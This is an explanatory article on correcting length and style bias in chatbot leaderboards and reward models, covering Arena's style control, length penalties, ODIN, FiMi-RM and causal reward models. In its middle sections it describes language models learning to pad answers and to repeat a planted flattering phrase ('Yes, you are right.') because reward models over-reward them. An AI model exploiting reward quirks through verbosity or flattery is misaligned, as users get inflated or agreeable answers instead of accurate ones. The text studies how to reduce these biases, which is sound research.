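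### What Arena corrects for now

Arena still publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control, and LMArena has made the code for the calculation public in *Arena-Rank*. A correction that works for one kind of answer doesn't necessarily work for another. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, so in August 2025 Arena made the uncorrected formula the default for its search leaderboard again.

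In May 2026, Arena added two more terms after it started counting votes from battles that interrupt an ordinary chat. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the model they had been talking to. Analysts can remove the whole position effect without removing any real difference in quality if chance decides which answer appears on the left, because left-hand answers are then no better on average. Whether to remove the familiarity effect is less clear, because an answer that continues in the style of the conversation may really fit it better.

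Since November 2025, Arena has also had separate leaderboards for medicine and healthcare, legal and government questions, and business and finance. These are more relevant to chatbot advice, but voters may include doctors and lawyers as well as laypeople, and a vote doesn't establish that the winning answer was correct. Style control can therefore reduce the reward for long medical answers without showing whether the remaining preference is for accurate ones.

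### Length penalties and separate scores

Developers have to correct the reward to change how a model writes, since correcting a ranking leaves the writing as it is. Singhal and colleagues tried the most direct correction, a length penalty that subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for every token.

In the bell-curve model of preference training, the mean answer length is sensitive to the size of the length penalty. Each extra 100 words added 0.3 points of reward, and training raised the mean from 200 words to 392. A penalty of 0.3 points per 100 words would keep the mean at 200, and a penalty of 0.4 would reduce it to 136. If longer answers had earned 0.2 of the 0.3 points with useful content, only 0.1 would be inflation, and a penalty of 0.1 would give a mean of 328 words.

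ODIN, a 2024 method by Lichang Chen and colleagues, splits the reward model's output into two scores, one for length and one for quality. Training reduces the quality score's correlation with length. Developers then train the language model on the quality score alone.

Park and colleagues (2024) apply a penalty to direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model to correct. If the training goal subtracts α points per token, the rearranged formula for the reward gains a term α × length. Substituting it into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the log-odds that people prefer the chosen answer y₁ to the rejected answer y₂:

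β log(π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) − β log(π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)) + α(length of y₁ − length of y₂)

When people chose the longer answer, the last term already accounts for part of their choice, so the model changes less in response. It changes more when they chose the shorter answer.

### Fitting the bias before removing it

Simple length penalties are based on the assumption that every extra word raises the reward equally. Zhao and colleagues found otherwise in their reward models, where reward rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off and sometimes fell slightly. If length adds one point over the first 100 tokens and nothing after that, a penalty of one point per 100 tokens would be right for short answers but would take three points from a 300-token answer that had gained only one.

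Their method, FiMi-RM, has three stages. They first train an ordinary reward model, complete with its length bias. They then train a small network that sees only the length of an answer and tries to predict its reward, so it learns the shape of the bias. Finally, they train the reward model further with the loss

L = L_BT + |ρ(r, r̂)|

L_BT is the Bradley–Terry loss, which falls when the reward model gives higher scores to the responses people chose. ρ is the correlation between the reward r and the prediction r̂ that the small network makes from length alone. To lower the total, the reward model has to keep predicting human choices while making its rewards hard to predict from length. Training alternates between the two models, eight steps each, because the form of the length bias changes as the reward model improves.

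The table shows the results for a reward model based on Qwen2.5-7B. To test the effect on answers, Zhao and colleagues had each reward model choose one answer from each of 8,000 pairs and trained a language model on those choices. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's answers with those of the starting model.

| Reward model | Agreed with people who chose the longer answer | Agreed with people who chose the shorter answer | Win rate after training | Average tokens after training |
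|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 80.7% | 56.9% | 61.7% | 254 |
| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 62.9% | 227 |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 63.2% | 244 |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 67.3% | 174 |

The uncorrected model was 24 percentage points better at predicting choices of the longer answer than choices of the shorter one, and FiMi-RM reduced this gap to 8 points. FiMi-RM also agreed with people slightly less often overall (69.8% against 70.1%). Zhao and colleagues argue that this drop is not a loss of ability, because a reward model can score well on this test just by favouring longer answers.

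The win rates support them to some extent, because GPT-4 preferred the shortest answers in the table most often even though it tends to prefer long ones. The advantage was much smaller with another base model, Gemma2-9B, where FiMi-RM won 61.6% of comparisons, ODIN 61.2% and the uncorrected model 59.8%. GPT-4's preference is also no substitute for checking whether the answers are correct. The results don't show whether lay readers would find the shorter answers as convincing, or whether they should.

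### Causal reward models

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that aims for a stricter standard. The reward should stay the same when only an irrelevant feature of an answer changes. Training on this directly would require two versions of each answer, and Wang and colleagues consider it very hard to cut a response from length 100 to length 50 without changing anything else about it.

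They therefore use a weaker condition. They sort answers into groups by length and add a penalty to the usual loss whenever rewards are distributed differently across the groups. In this "unconditional" version, long answers as a group can't get higher rewards than short ones, even if they are better more often. A "conditional" version applies the penalty separately to the answers people chose and the ones they rejected. Long answers can then get higher rewards on average if people choose them more often, but this also keeps some of the raters' preference for length.

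The approach works for any feature that developers can sort answers by, including a phrase. In one experiment, the researchers planted "Yes, you are right." in the chosen answer 80% of the time and in the rejected answer otherwise. After training with an ordinary reward model, the language model used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers for 92.7% of test questions. That share fell to 62.6% with the unconditional version of the approach and 19.8% with the conditional one.

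The measure may exaggerate the improvement. If a model uses the phrase in 96.8% of its answers to every question, the chance that all 50 answers to a question contain it is 0.968⁵⁰, or about 20%. A fall from 92.7% to 19.8% could therefore mean that the phrase became only slightly less common, dropping from 99.8% of answers to 96.8%. It could also mean that the phrase disappeared from the answers to most questions. The published percentages don't distinguish between the two.

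The test also isn't a good model of sycophancy. The user in the researchers' template always suggests the correct answer, so "Yes, you are right" is often a reasonable reply. Removing that stock phrase is different from teaching a model to contradict someone who is wrong about antibiotics.

### Credit that length and warmth deserve

The main objection to all these corrections is that length and warmth can make advice better, so removing their whole effect on ratings also removes credit the advice deserves. Zhao and colleagues raise this problem themselves, noting that people often prefer thorough explanations with evidence and sometimes ask for more detail.

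Wang and colleagues report a case where a correction went too far. They trained models to tell positive reviews from negative ones, using data in which every positive review mentioned a particular topic, such as a film's music. The conditional version of the correction made models rely less on the topic and greatly improved their accuracy on restaurant reviews, but on film reviews average accuracy fell from about 74% to about 60%.

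Analysts can't use a regression on votes to determine how much of the effect of style to remove, because the regression contains no measure of correctness. This is another case of omitted-variable bias. Li and colleagues give the example of a reasoning question, where a step-by-step explanation makes an answer both longer and better. In the example with models A and B, style control gives A 55% whether its extra 100 words were repetition or a life-saving warning.

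Researchers can answer the objection with the editing experiment suggested for length. They take the battles in which A wrote 300 words, cut only repetition to bring its answers down to 200, and have raters compare each original with its shortened version. Suppose the raters choose the original 54% of the time, which is log-odds of 0.16. A's advantage in those battles was 0.42 higher than in the equal-length ones, so 0.16 of that is inflation and the remaining 0.26 comes from the extra content in A's answers. If the effects add up as the formula assumes, removing only the inflation gives A 61% of those battles and 58% overall. The raw figure of 60% was therefore about 2 points too high, and the style-controlled 55% was about 3 points too low.

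The same pairs could correct a reward model. Developers would add them to the training data as ties, and the Bradley–Terry loss for a tie is lowest when both versions get the same reward. Unlike a length penalty, this would teach the reward model to ignore repetition and still reward a useful addition. However, if shortening an answer removes something important, the higher rating the original earns for it will be miscounted as inflation.

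Warmth should be easier to edit than length, because a writer can remove "I'm so sorry" without changing the advice. But a reward model that gave no credit for warmth would also give none for the comfort that some people want. It is up to developers to decide how much a kind sentence should count. Once they have stopped it from raising the score for correctness, they can give it a small, separate reward.

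Such pairs cannot be made for confident tone, because the degree of certainty is part of the claim. Developers would do better to reward certainty when the answer is right and doubt when it is wrong. This would push a model towards wording that matches its confidence, like the wording Steyvers and colleagues used.

Tone is also much harder to measure than length. A program can count words without error, but someone has to judge whether a sentence is warm, and whether it endorses the user's view or only acknowledges a feeling. The trained annotators in the study by Chi and colleagues agreed well about soothing but poorly about endorsement. A correction for unwarranted agreement would need endorsement labels, and the annotators' disagreements would carry over to any classifier trained on those labels. Neither Arena's nor Scale AI's regression terms include expressed certainty.
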